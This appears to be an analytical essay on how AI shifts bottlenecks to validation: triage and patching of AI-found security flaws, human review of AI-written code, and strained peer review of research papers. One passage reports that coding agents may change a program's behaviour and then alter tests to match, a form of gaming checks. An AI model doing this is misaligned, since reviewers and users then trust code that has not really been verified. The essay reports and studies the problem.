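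Hiring more people to sort the reports isn't easy either. In *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), Casey Ellis, who writes about the disclosure of security flaws, disputes the idea that the work is repetitive, hard to get wrong and fixable with more staff. He says that useful and useless reports have both increased about tenfold, and that the queues were designed never to miss a real flaw, which means a team has to look at every report.

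### Moving validation to the maintainers

In October, Anthropic offered maintainers OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly searches a project's code and sends them the results without human review, so they don't have to wait in Anthropic's queue. Each report describes the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Maintainers have to sign up. They can specify which parts of the code to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports at any time. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory 90-day deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding and notifies the project.

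The early findings from Anthropic's AI scans were good. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working demonstration of the flaw, because an engineer can check those at once.

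Curl joined the programme and received 45 findings. VulnCheck reports that by early November curl had published 34 of them: six confirmed as low-severity security flaws, 19 judged not to be security flaws and nine not yet assessed. Yet Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 identified real problems. Both accounts can be right, because most of the problems were ordinary bugs. No user had ever run into these bugs, so many of them were unimportant in practice. Eleven were still waiting for attention when he wrote, and he was thinking about leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

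A scanner can be right nine times out of ten and still give a maintainer mostly low-value work. The effort spent per real finding depends on what the maintainer counts as real, and an obscure bug matters little to a maintainer working through urgent security reports.

The scanner removes some duplicated effort, because an outside firm no longer has to learn an unfamiliar program, reproduce the flaw and write a report that the maintainer then checks again. But the maintainers who now do the checking also write the patches, so rejecting false findings takes time away from repair, which was already the slowest stage. Anthropic seems aware of this, since *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It could well help those projects, but in an overloaded one it would shift the backlog of unchecked findings to the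 maintainers, who have the least time to deal with it.

Anthropic has also given open-source security organisations $4 million and plans to provide $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The money can pay maintainers for their work, but the credits help with repairs only to the extent that Claude can do the checking and patching.

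### Companies that repair their own code

Repair has gone much faster where the people who find a flaw also control the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Finding flaws had evidently been Mozilla's bottleneck, since finding more led directly to fixing more.

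Anthropic also sells companies a tool that searches their code and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, companies used Claude to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day in the open-source programme. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the companies' flaws may have been easier and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outsiders. A company can also order its engineers to drop other work, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the flaw matters.

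Microsoft is also releasing more patches. Hendrix and Faler note a record 622 fixes in July's monthly release, and by October the figure was over 1,400 (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). A rich company can evidently expand its repair capacity quickly when it decides to pay for it. However, much of the software such companies use comes from open-source projects that cannot do the same.

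### Installing the patches

Every patch from Microsoft or an open-source project becomes a task for the organisations that run the software. Glasswing accounts for only a small part of this work. By 13 November, the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Garrity's 442 Anthropic entries were about 0.5% of the year's total when he counted. AI isn't the only cause of the increase. Some of it comes from more generous labelling, because the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, now issue their own CVE numbers and give them to almost any bug that could affect a running system.

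Bank of America responded by bringing in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to join some 3,000 of its own technical staff already working on flaws found by Mythos and other models, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the cost at over $200 million, but this sum also includes work on money-laundering controls, according to *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (CBINEWS, 2026), and Moynihan didn't say how much went to each. He expects the cost to fall over time. If he is right, the bank is working through a backlog of old flaws, for which temporary staff make sense, but it will have to keep the contractors if AI continues to find new flaws at the same rate.

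Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is instead changing its schedule to release kernel fixes every two weeks. It also aims to give users a temporary workaround, where a safe one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A workaround, such as switching off the affected feature, reduces the danger until the patch is ready. This takes some pressure off the repair stage, though users then have to apply both the workaround and the patch.

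Faster installation has its own risk. Administrators normally test a patch before installing it widely because patches sometimes break things, and a rush leaves less time for testing. When a series of large outages hit the United States in November 2026, many people suspected that this was the cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that the organisations had given:

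| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Microsoft | Partly a failed server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
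| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

Only the NSA outage has a stated link to security patching. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and governments urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after that patching, including the NSA's. His account fits the agency's, since installing patches is routine maintenance.

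The evidence for the other outages is weak. Microsoft's outage began with a fix, but the company hasn't said what the fix was for, and it ruled out AI as a cause. An internal update at Apple might have contained security patches or new features. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Big outages also happened before AI found any flaws, so a cluster in one week proves little. Better evidence would come from comparing how often patches fail, and how much testing they receive, with earlier years.

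### Whether attackers face the same constraint

Attackers can use AI to look for flaws too, and they also get a mixture of real and false findings. Valsorda thinks they "probably have the same triage bottleneck" as defenders. If so, sorting through so many findings would slow both sides down, and the danger from unpatched flaws would grow more slowly than the number of flaws.

After finding a flaw, however, attackers and defenders have different work to do. A maintainer has to decide whether the flaw matters, write a patch that doesn't break anything, and wait for thousands of organisations to install it. An attacker can skip these steps and may need only one flaw that works against a valuable target, whereas defenders remain exposed through any serious flaw they have missed. In terms of the minimum rule, the attacker's pipeline lacks some of the defender's slowest stages.

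The best available figure for judging whether attackers face a similar bottleneck is the share of published flaws they are known to have exploited. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026), from a French technology site, that share has stayed near 1.4% even though the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled. VulnCheck attributes most of that rise to AI. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws means about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate the year before. If attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws, the share should have fallen by half. It held steady, which is evidence against attackers facing a bottleneck as tight as the maintainers'.

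The figure doesn't show that AI has given attackers a great advantage either, because the share should then have risen. The figure also leaves out unnoticed exploitation, and flaws published in the autumn have had little time to be exploited. By early November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic. The general rate implies about six, but the difference may mean nothing because the numbers are so small and most of the flaws are so new.

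Attackers may also gain from the defenders' own work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before most users have a patch. Secrecy during the 90 days then protects users less than it used to, and quick repair and installation matter more. Keeping the thousands of candidates in Anthropic's queue private likewise helps only until someone else's AI finds them. Valsorda expects freely available models to catch up with the leading ones within one to three months, while maintainers would need years to clear the queue at their current pace.

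## AI-written code, where review is the slow step

Most changes to a program add features or fix ordinary bugs rather than patch security holes, and AI now helps write many of them. The developer works on a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request to show colleagues the proposed change and ask them to accept it. Automated tests run, and one or more colleagues read the code, comment on it and ask for corrections. Once they approve the change, the developer merges it into the main code, and the team later deploys a new version for users to run. If the change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it with another pull request.

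Testing and review both validate code. Computers do the testing, so when AI writes more code, the extra validation work falls mostly on the people who review it.

### What reviewers look for that tests miss

Tests compare a program's results on chosen inputs with the expected results, so they find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. METR (2026) measured how much tests miss in pull requests that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives agents real bugs from open-source projects and counts a bug as fixed if the new code passes the tests. According to The Decoder, four experienced maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 of these pull requests. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

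The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code included poor quality, damage to unrelated parts of the program and failure to do the main job, according to a summary on daily.dev. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after comments. Newer agents that can respond to a reviewer would probably do better. A team that relied on tests alone would have accepted about twice as much of this code as the maintainers wanted.

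Reviewers also judge whether the team should make the change at all. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) adds that they have to notice requirements nobody wrote down. He says they should read changes to the tests with particular care, because an agent may alter what the program does and then "fix" the test to match. Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects and uses AI heavily himself, thinks AI-written code is slow to review because the reasons behind it are missing. A human author can explain why they chose an approach, but developers usually throw away an agent's reasoning once the code is finished. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

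### Measurements from thousands of teams

Several companies that sell software for tracking engineering teams' work can use it to compare thousands of teams. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Pearson's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* (2026) reports data from his employer, LinearB, which also sells AI code review. Jellyfish worked with OpenAI, which sells coding models, on data from more than 500 companies. DX's *AI productivity gains* covers more than 400 companies, ten times as many as DX's first published sample.

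| Source | What it compares | Pull requests per developer | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faros | Each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest, over about two years to March 2026 | 16% more merged | Median time in review up 441% |
| Pearson | 8.1 million pull requests, made with and without AI | Not given | Wait for a reviewer about five times as long, review itself 23% shorter |
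| Jellyfish | Companies in weeks of higher and lower AI use, period not stated | 113% more at full use than at none | Median time from start to finish down 24% |
| DX | Each company as its AI use grew, November 2024 to February 2026 | Just under 8% more at the median company | Not given |

The gains in output range from DX's 8% to Jellyfish's 113%, partly because the companies define AI use differently. Jellyfish compares no use with use on every coding day. At DX's companies, AI use grew by 65% on average, and many developers were already using it at the start. If Jellyfish's trend is a straight line, a similar increase, from using AI on half of coding days to using it on 82%, would raise output by about a quarter. That is far less than 113%, but still three times what DX found.

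Selection probably explains much of the rest. Developers who use AI most may already have been the most productive, and companies that adopt it early may be growing faster anyway. Osmani cites GitClear, another analytics company, which found that people who used AI every day produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves had a year earlier.

Chen and Stratton (2026), two Harvard economists, also used Jellyfish data in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, but with a better comparison. They followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared the change at firms that adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't adopted it yet. Pull requests rose by 23% after firms adopted AI agents. They counted a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignored the tools, so the effect on regular users is probably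 larger. Still, the 23% estimate suggests that much of the 113% is due to which companies adopted AI and when.

Two other studies give results in the same range. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which employs the three researchers and owns one of the two tools studied. They estimate that engineers who adopted the tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

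*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It followed 802 developers at one software company, and their 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users, so it is unclear whether AI caused it.

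A target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. According to Reock in *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, this is why DX left out teams that set such targets for individual engineers. At this company, though, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

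In the Faros data, a team's quarters of highest AI use usually come later than its quarters of lowest use, so the effects of anything else that changed in those two years also look like effects of AI. Faros also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't see which ones stayed the same.

### What the randomized trials measure

Randomly assigning AI use avoids the bias that arises when keen developers choose AI for themselves. METR's first trial, which found a 19% slowdown, used AI tools from early 2025 that are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on.

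Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers both results unreliable. Some 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger.

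By November 2026, METR was trying a design that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times over the older model.

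The task needs very little human review because a clock can measure whether a program runs faster. The pilot is good evidence that generation is still speeding up, but teams whose code has to pass a human reviewer may see less of that gain. The gain may also be smaller on older code. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain the slowdown METR originally found, since the developers in its study were working on mature projects.

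### Whether review takes longer

Most of the data indicate that review takes longer when AI writes the code. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, review times rose, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

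Faros' figure of 441% is much higher than He and colleagues' 20%, partly because the two figures come from different comparisons. AI-assisted pull requests tend to be larger, and He and colleagues adjusted for size while Faros did not. He and colleagues also compared pull requests within the same month, which misses the delay an overloaded reviewer causes for all pull requests, including those written by hand. So 20% probably understates how much AI slows review overall, while 441% includes anything else that, over the period, slowed the teams Faros studied.

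In LinearB's data, pull requests made with AI waited more than 16 hours for a reviewer, compared with a little over three hours for the others. The reviews then took 194 minutes versus 252, even though the AI-assisted pull requests were about two and a half times as large. Pearson suspects that reviewers only skim them, which seems likely, though some of the code may be easier to read. He and his colleagues found that most of the extra delay came after the first human review, so the two sources differ on when the delay occurs.

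Jellyfish's result seems to contradict this, because the time from start to finish fell as AI use rose. That time may include writing the code, which AI shortens. The company studied by He and colleagues suggests another explanation, which is that the typical pull request can get faster even as careful review gets slower. During 2025, the time from first commit (the first saved version of the code) to merging rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests. This threshold fell in 2026, but mainly because more pull requests skipped human review. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, it peaked at 114 hours and stayed around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

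### Whether review limits delivery

Slower review doesn't necessarily reduce how much software gets finished. The clearest test of whether it does would be to add reviewers to randomly chosen teams and see whether output rises, but none of these studies did that.

Chen and Stratton come closest. AI agents led to 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks that firms finished and put into use rose by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain. Together with the longer reviews and extra revisions, this is fairly good evidence that review held back delivery at a typical firm, though some of the extra code may not have been useful.

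Quartz (2026) reported an even larger gap. In a study of more than 100,000 developers, the latest AI tools led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases. Line counts exaggerate the gap, since AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job.

DX's small gains are weaker evidence, because Amdahl's law alone could explain them. A study that DX discusses found that developers at Microsoft spent only about 14% of their time writing code. If AI doubled their coding speed, total output would rise by about 7.5% (1 / (0.86 + 0.07) ≈ 1.075), which is almost exactly what DX found.

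Faros' data give mixed support to its argument that review is holding output back. Developers finished 66% more large projects, which is hard to explain if Faros is right. But weekly deployments were about 12% lower in the tenth of the sample that records them.

In the study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer, a sign of careful review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with such a comment therefore rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, or only about 1.1 times per reviewer. Reviewers were already doing nearly as much careful review as they could manage.

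The company did not keep to its old review standard, and its output of merged code doubled. If it had kept to that standard, review would have become the bottleneck. Whether review limits delivery therefore depends partly on whether the team insists on review.

### Whether quality falls

AI-written code seems to contain more problems before review. Osmani reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. METR's maintainers also rejected a lot of AI-written code that passed its tests. Users are affected by the problems that remain after review, and the evidence on how many remain is mixed.

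Faros found 29% more bugs per pull request and 54% more per developer, but the average pull request had also grown by 51%. If these averages describe roughly the same teams, the number of bugs per line fell by about 15%. Faros says it still needs to examine whether larger pull requests explain most of the decline in quality. The total number of bugs matters more to users than the number per line, because at the same rate, a longer program has more bugs for them to run into.

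Faros' most alarming figure is a 243% rise in incidents (failures in running systems) per pull request. Monthly incidents rose by only 58%. Both could be true of the same teams only if they merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, but Faros says developers merged 16% more. The two figures probably come from different sets of teams, or from averages distorted by a few extreme teams. The 58% is easier to believe, although AI may not have caused all of that rise either.

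He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. Jellyfish also saw no large increase in reverts, but it found that the share of pull requests linked to bug reports rose from 7.5% to 9.5%, which could mean that AI caused more bugs or helped people fix more of them. All of these measures detect failures that people notice quickly, but they would not detect code that works today but that nobody on the team understands well enough to change next year.

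The evidence is strongest for the claim that review takes longer. The evidence that review limits delivery at many firms is good but less direct. The evidence that finished code has got worse per line is weak, but the total number of faults has probably risen with the amount of code.

### When a team lowers its own standard

A backlog of unpatched software flaws stays visible because each flaw remains until someone fixes it. With ordinary code, a team can clear its review queue in an afternoon by approving everything in it. The queue then looks under control, but the overload may show up as faults in the running program, possibly months later.

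It is hard to measure how often reviewers approve code without reading it, but they often approve it without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of pull requests had a human approval with no written comment, both before and after the surge. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

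Some of this was a deliberate choice. AI reviewers came to cover 84% of pull requests, and the company began to let some of them through with automatic approval. (AI reviewers are useful alongside people but not yet ready to replace them, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*)

Elsewhere, review standards may have dropped without anyone deciding to lower them. Faros found 31% more pull requests merged with no review by either a person or an AI. Osmani finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because he thinks reviewers couldn't keep up. However, Faros doesn't say how common unreviewed merges were before. If they were 10% of the total, they might now be 13%. If the 31% refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share, the share rose by less, because developers were merging 16% more pull requests overall.

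Reviewing less is sometimes reasonable. Osmani suggests matching the effort to the damage a fault could do. A small settings change would get a glance, while code that handles payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a person who knows the system. A developer working alone on a program with no users can skip most human review. Much of the earlier review may also have been a formality, which would fit with the steady revert rate at the company that reduced it.

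A team that counts only open and merged pull requests can't tell whether it is skipping reviews sensibly or neglecting them. It also needs to record which code a person has read, and to check whether later faults come from code that nobody read.

### Open-source projects that limit AI contributions

Open-source maintainers have less freedom to lower their standards. They often have to maintain the code they accept for years, and much of it comes from strangers who may not be around to fix it. Osmani cites a study of 33,707 pull requests by AI agents, in which about 28% merged almost immediately. On the others, agents often stopped responding once a reviewer's feedback called for judgment, which wasted the reviewer's time. In another study he mentions, 38% of rejected agent pull requests failed because reviewers abandoned them.

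Some projects have responded by refusing AI-written code. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In 2025, QEMU, a program that simulates computer hardware, adopted a policy of declining AI-generated code, mainly because contributors can't certify who holds the rights to it. Neither ban was only a response to the review workload, so faster review wouldn't necessarily lead either project to lift its ban.

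To reduce their workload, the maintainers of the drawing program tldraw announced in January 2026 that they would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors, whether or not the contributors had used AI. This rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on AI because maintainers can see who sent a pull request but often can't tell how that person wrote it, as curl found with its security reports. However, the rule also turns away careful human contributors, some of whom might have become maintainers.

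Osmani would rather keep projects open and refuse to review anything that arrives without evidence. He wants a statement of the change's purpose, a reasonably small amount of code, the test output and proof that somebody ran the code. This returns to the contributor some of the work that AI had shifted to the reviewer. AI can easily write a convincing statement of purpose, so the statement alone won't keep out careless submissions. Test results are harder to fake, because the project's own computers can rerun the tests before a maintainer looks at the code.

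## Research papers, where expert attention is the slow step

Few research papers come with tests that a computer can rerun, so journals and conferences ask experts to read them, a process called peer review or refereeing. An editor looks at each submission first and may reject it at once (a desk rejection). The rest go to two or more referees, who write reports and recommend whether to accept. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, weighs the referees' reports on a batch of papers.

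Referees check whether a paper is correct, as far as they can without repeating the work. They also judge whether it is important. Nobody can keep up with everything in a field, so researchers treat acceptance by a good journal as a reason to spend time on a paper.

Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that journals and conferences almost never pay referees, and that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the work. The supply of referees grows slowly because they need years of experience in the field, and editors who are short of them can't attract more by raising pay. Dahl, who runs the ScholarOne software that many journals use to handle submissions, adds in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that the pressures that make researchers submit more also make them less willing to review. A reader of his article replied, citing a 2025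 report, that researchers' availability as referees fell by almost a third between 2018 and 2024. If that is right, the shortage began before AI could write a passable paper.

### How fast submissions have grown

AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its January 2026 meeting and sent about 23,000 to referees after removing those that broke its rules (AAAI, 2026). ICLR, another AI conference, had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). It has about 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, in which the organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, describe how they are preparing for a surge of their own.

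| Where | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI | About 15,000 for 2025 | Nearly 29,000 for 2026 | 1.9 times |
| ICLR | 19,525 for 2026 | About 60,000 for 2027 | 3.1 times |
| STOC | About 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | 2.1 times |
| arXiv, all fields | 20,569 in September 2024 | 40,363 in September 2026 | 2 times in two years |

The figure of 60,000 for ICLR probably includes papers that the organisers will remove. If they remove a fifth, as AAAI did, the true increase is about 2.5 times.

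Journals using ScholarOne received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase was 81% at the smallest journals, which often rely on part-time editors, and 20% at the largest.

Editors were already rejecting more papers without sending them to referees. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports 2.49 desk rejections for every accepted paper, up from 1.69 in 2022. According to Dahl's figures, desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%, while decisions of all kinds grew by 43%. Dahl takes this as a sign of falling quality. It could be, but a journal with a fixed number of referees would also have to desk-reject more papers if their quality had stayed the same.

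Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, published a letter in which a journal gave a shortage of referees as its reason for rejecting a paper he had co-authored on bioinformatics software. Submissions had increased dramatically, and "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". One letter can't show how common such rejections are, and most editors probably wouldn't give the reason so frankly. As a referee himself, Turner had reviewed 13 papers for a different journal in six months and was turning down more requests than ever.

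### How much of the growth comes from AI

Scientific publishing was growing long before AI could help write papers. Researchers worldwide published about 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, according to figures cited in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026).

ArXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before any referee has seen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, growth of 9.6% a year. At that rate, it would have received about 24,700 in September 2026, but it received 40,363. By this rough estimate, the earlier trend accounts for about a fifth of the increase since 2024, and something new accounts for the rest. AI is the obvious candidate, though this calculation can't rule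 out other causes.

Nee and colleagues use a more careful method on mathematics. They built a weighted blend of arXiv's other fields, choosing the weights so that it closely tracked mathematics from 2018 to 2025, and then compared the two in 2026. From January to August, arXiv listed 47,127 mathematics papers, up 33.5% on the year before and 11.9% more than the 42,113 the blend predicted. Other reasonable versions of the blend put the gap between 9.6% and 14.9%. When the researchers ran the same test on each of the previous three years, the largest gap was 6.6%, with fewer papers than predicted.

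The 11.9% figure measures how much faster mathematics grew than a blend of comparable fields. The physicists and economists whose papers make up the blend also use AI, so the blend already includes some of AI's effect, and the full effect could be a good deal larger.

The number of new mathematics papers rose by 33.6% and the number of names on them rose by 17.2%, so a little over half of the growth came from additional authors and the rest from more papers per author. The number of authors with ten or more papers in those eight months rose from 107 in 2025 to 289 in 2026. AI may also have brought in some of the additional authors. Among authors with at least five papers, the number with none in the same months of the previous two years rose from 90 to 267.

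It is harder to tell how much AI has increased submissions to the AI conferences. ICLR's submissions grew by 60% between its 2024 and 2025 meetings, before AI could carry out much of a research project, so the boom in the field itself must explain a lot of that growth. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an analysis by Contaldi that found a sudden acceleration in arXiv's growth in the winter of 2025–26, but not in the AI categories. The field's growth can't fully explain the jump to 60,000, because no field trains three times as many researchers in a year. Some of the jump may come from authors resubmitting the same papers. The same source describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which overworked referees make more mistakes, so more authors think it worth taking a chance on submitting, which adds to the referees' work.

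### Whether each paper gets less attention

Nee and colleagues argue that if researchers produce k times as many papers and the supply of refereeing stays fixed, each paper gets 1/k as much attention on average. For example, if referees have 1,000 hours for 100 papers, each paper gets 10 hours. With 300 papers, each gets 3 hours and 20 minutes.

An editor can give stronger papers more than the average review time by rejecting the weakest ones quickly. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 200 weakest papers takes 50 hours and leaves 9.5 hours for each of the other 100. As with bug reports, this saves less time when AI makes weak submissions more convincing.

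The other assumption, that the supply of refereeing stays fixed, didn't hold at AAAI. The number of papers under review nearly doubled, but the committee nearly tripled, to more than 28,000 people, so each paper had about one and a half times as many committee members as the year before. AAAI managed this by expecting every author to join the reviewer pool. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports that every paper under review received at least two human reviews, and at least three if it passed the first round.

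It is less certain that those reviews were as good. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, worry that growth forces conferences to recruit "potentially less experienced reviewers". A committee that triples in a year might also match papers to experts less well. Jenkins and Taylor, who chaired the conference, think the matching worked and praise the team that built the matching system. They are hardly neutral, but they were close to the process. Neither account compares the quality of the matches with earlier years, so for now worse matching at AAAI is plausible but unmeasured.

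There is better evidence of a shortage among senior people. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) collects these counts for ICLR and for NeurIPS, another large AI conference:

| Conference | Papers | Listed reviewers | Area chairs | Papers per area chair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 624 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 | 14.1 |
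| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1,393 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 | 13.0 |

At both conferences, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers, while the number of area chairs grew more slowly. Organisers can enlist thousands of authors as reviewers by changing a rule, but they can't produce experienced area chairs that way.

Even the supply of ordinary referees did not keep up with submissions for long. ICLR listed 21,674 reviewers for 2026, 18% more than in 2025, while its papers increased by 68%. Listed reviewers per paper fell from about 1.6 to 1.1. Asking authors to review works when the additional papers come from new authors who are qualified to review. If the same people write more papers, each has to review more, and newcomers often can't review at all. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites ICLR's count that about a fifth of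 its 2026 submissions had no author who could serve as a referee.

The number of reviews also overstates the human attention behind them. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews for 2026, or 3.9 per paper. A firm that makes AI detectors judged 21% of ICLR's reviews to be entirely AI-written, according to a news report by Naddaf (2025) cited in *More Versus Better*, an editorial in *Organization Science*. If the firm is right, the average paper received about 3.1 reviews that a person had at least partly written. Detectors make mistakes, and a firm that sells them benefits from alarming results. But Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI while reviewing, so heavy use by some wouldn't be surprising.

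Acceptance can become less useful to researchers choosing what to read, even if no referee gets worse. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* finds that from 2023 to 2025, referees disagreed about the same paper as much as before, but fewer papers stood out as clear accepts. When more papers are close to the borderline, the same amount of disagreement affects more decisions.

### What the rationing rules use as a signal of effort

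ArXiv's volunteer moderators check that each paper is a real scholarly contribution, but they don't referee it. Boboris says they used to rely on a "practical limit" to how many papers anyone could write. They had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. AI removed that limit, so since 1 October 2026 arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at a time.

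ArXiv's advisory chair, Thomas Dietterich, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and use up much of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. ArXiv had already tried to reduce the load. In late 2025 it restricted review articles and opinion papers in computer science, in January it began requiring newcomers to find an established author to endorse them, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

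arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That doesn't mean the cap has failed, because a cap this high could never have reduced the total much. It allows 16 papers in eight months, and only 289 of about 59,000 mathematics authors had ten or more between January and August. STOC also required its authors to send their papers to arXiv before 2 November, which may explain part of the rise. A better test of the cap would be how many hours moderators spend and how long good papers wait.

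The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors take turns submitting.

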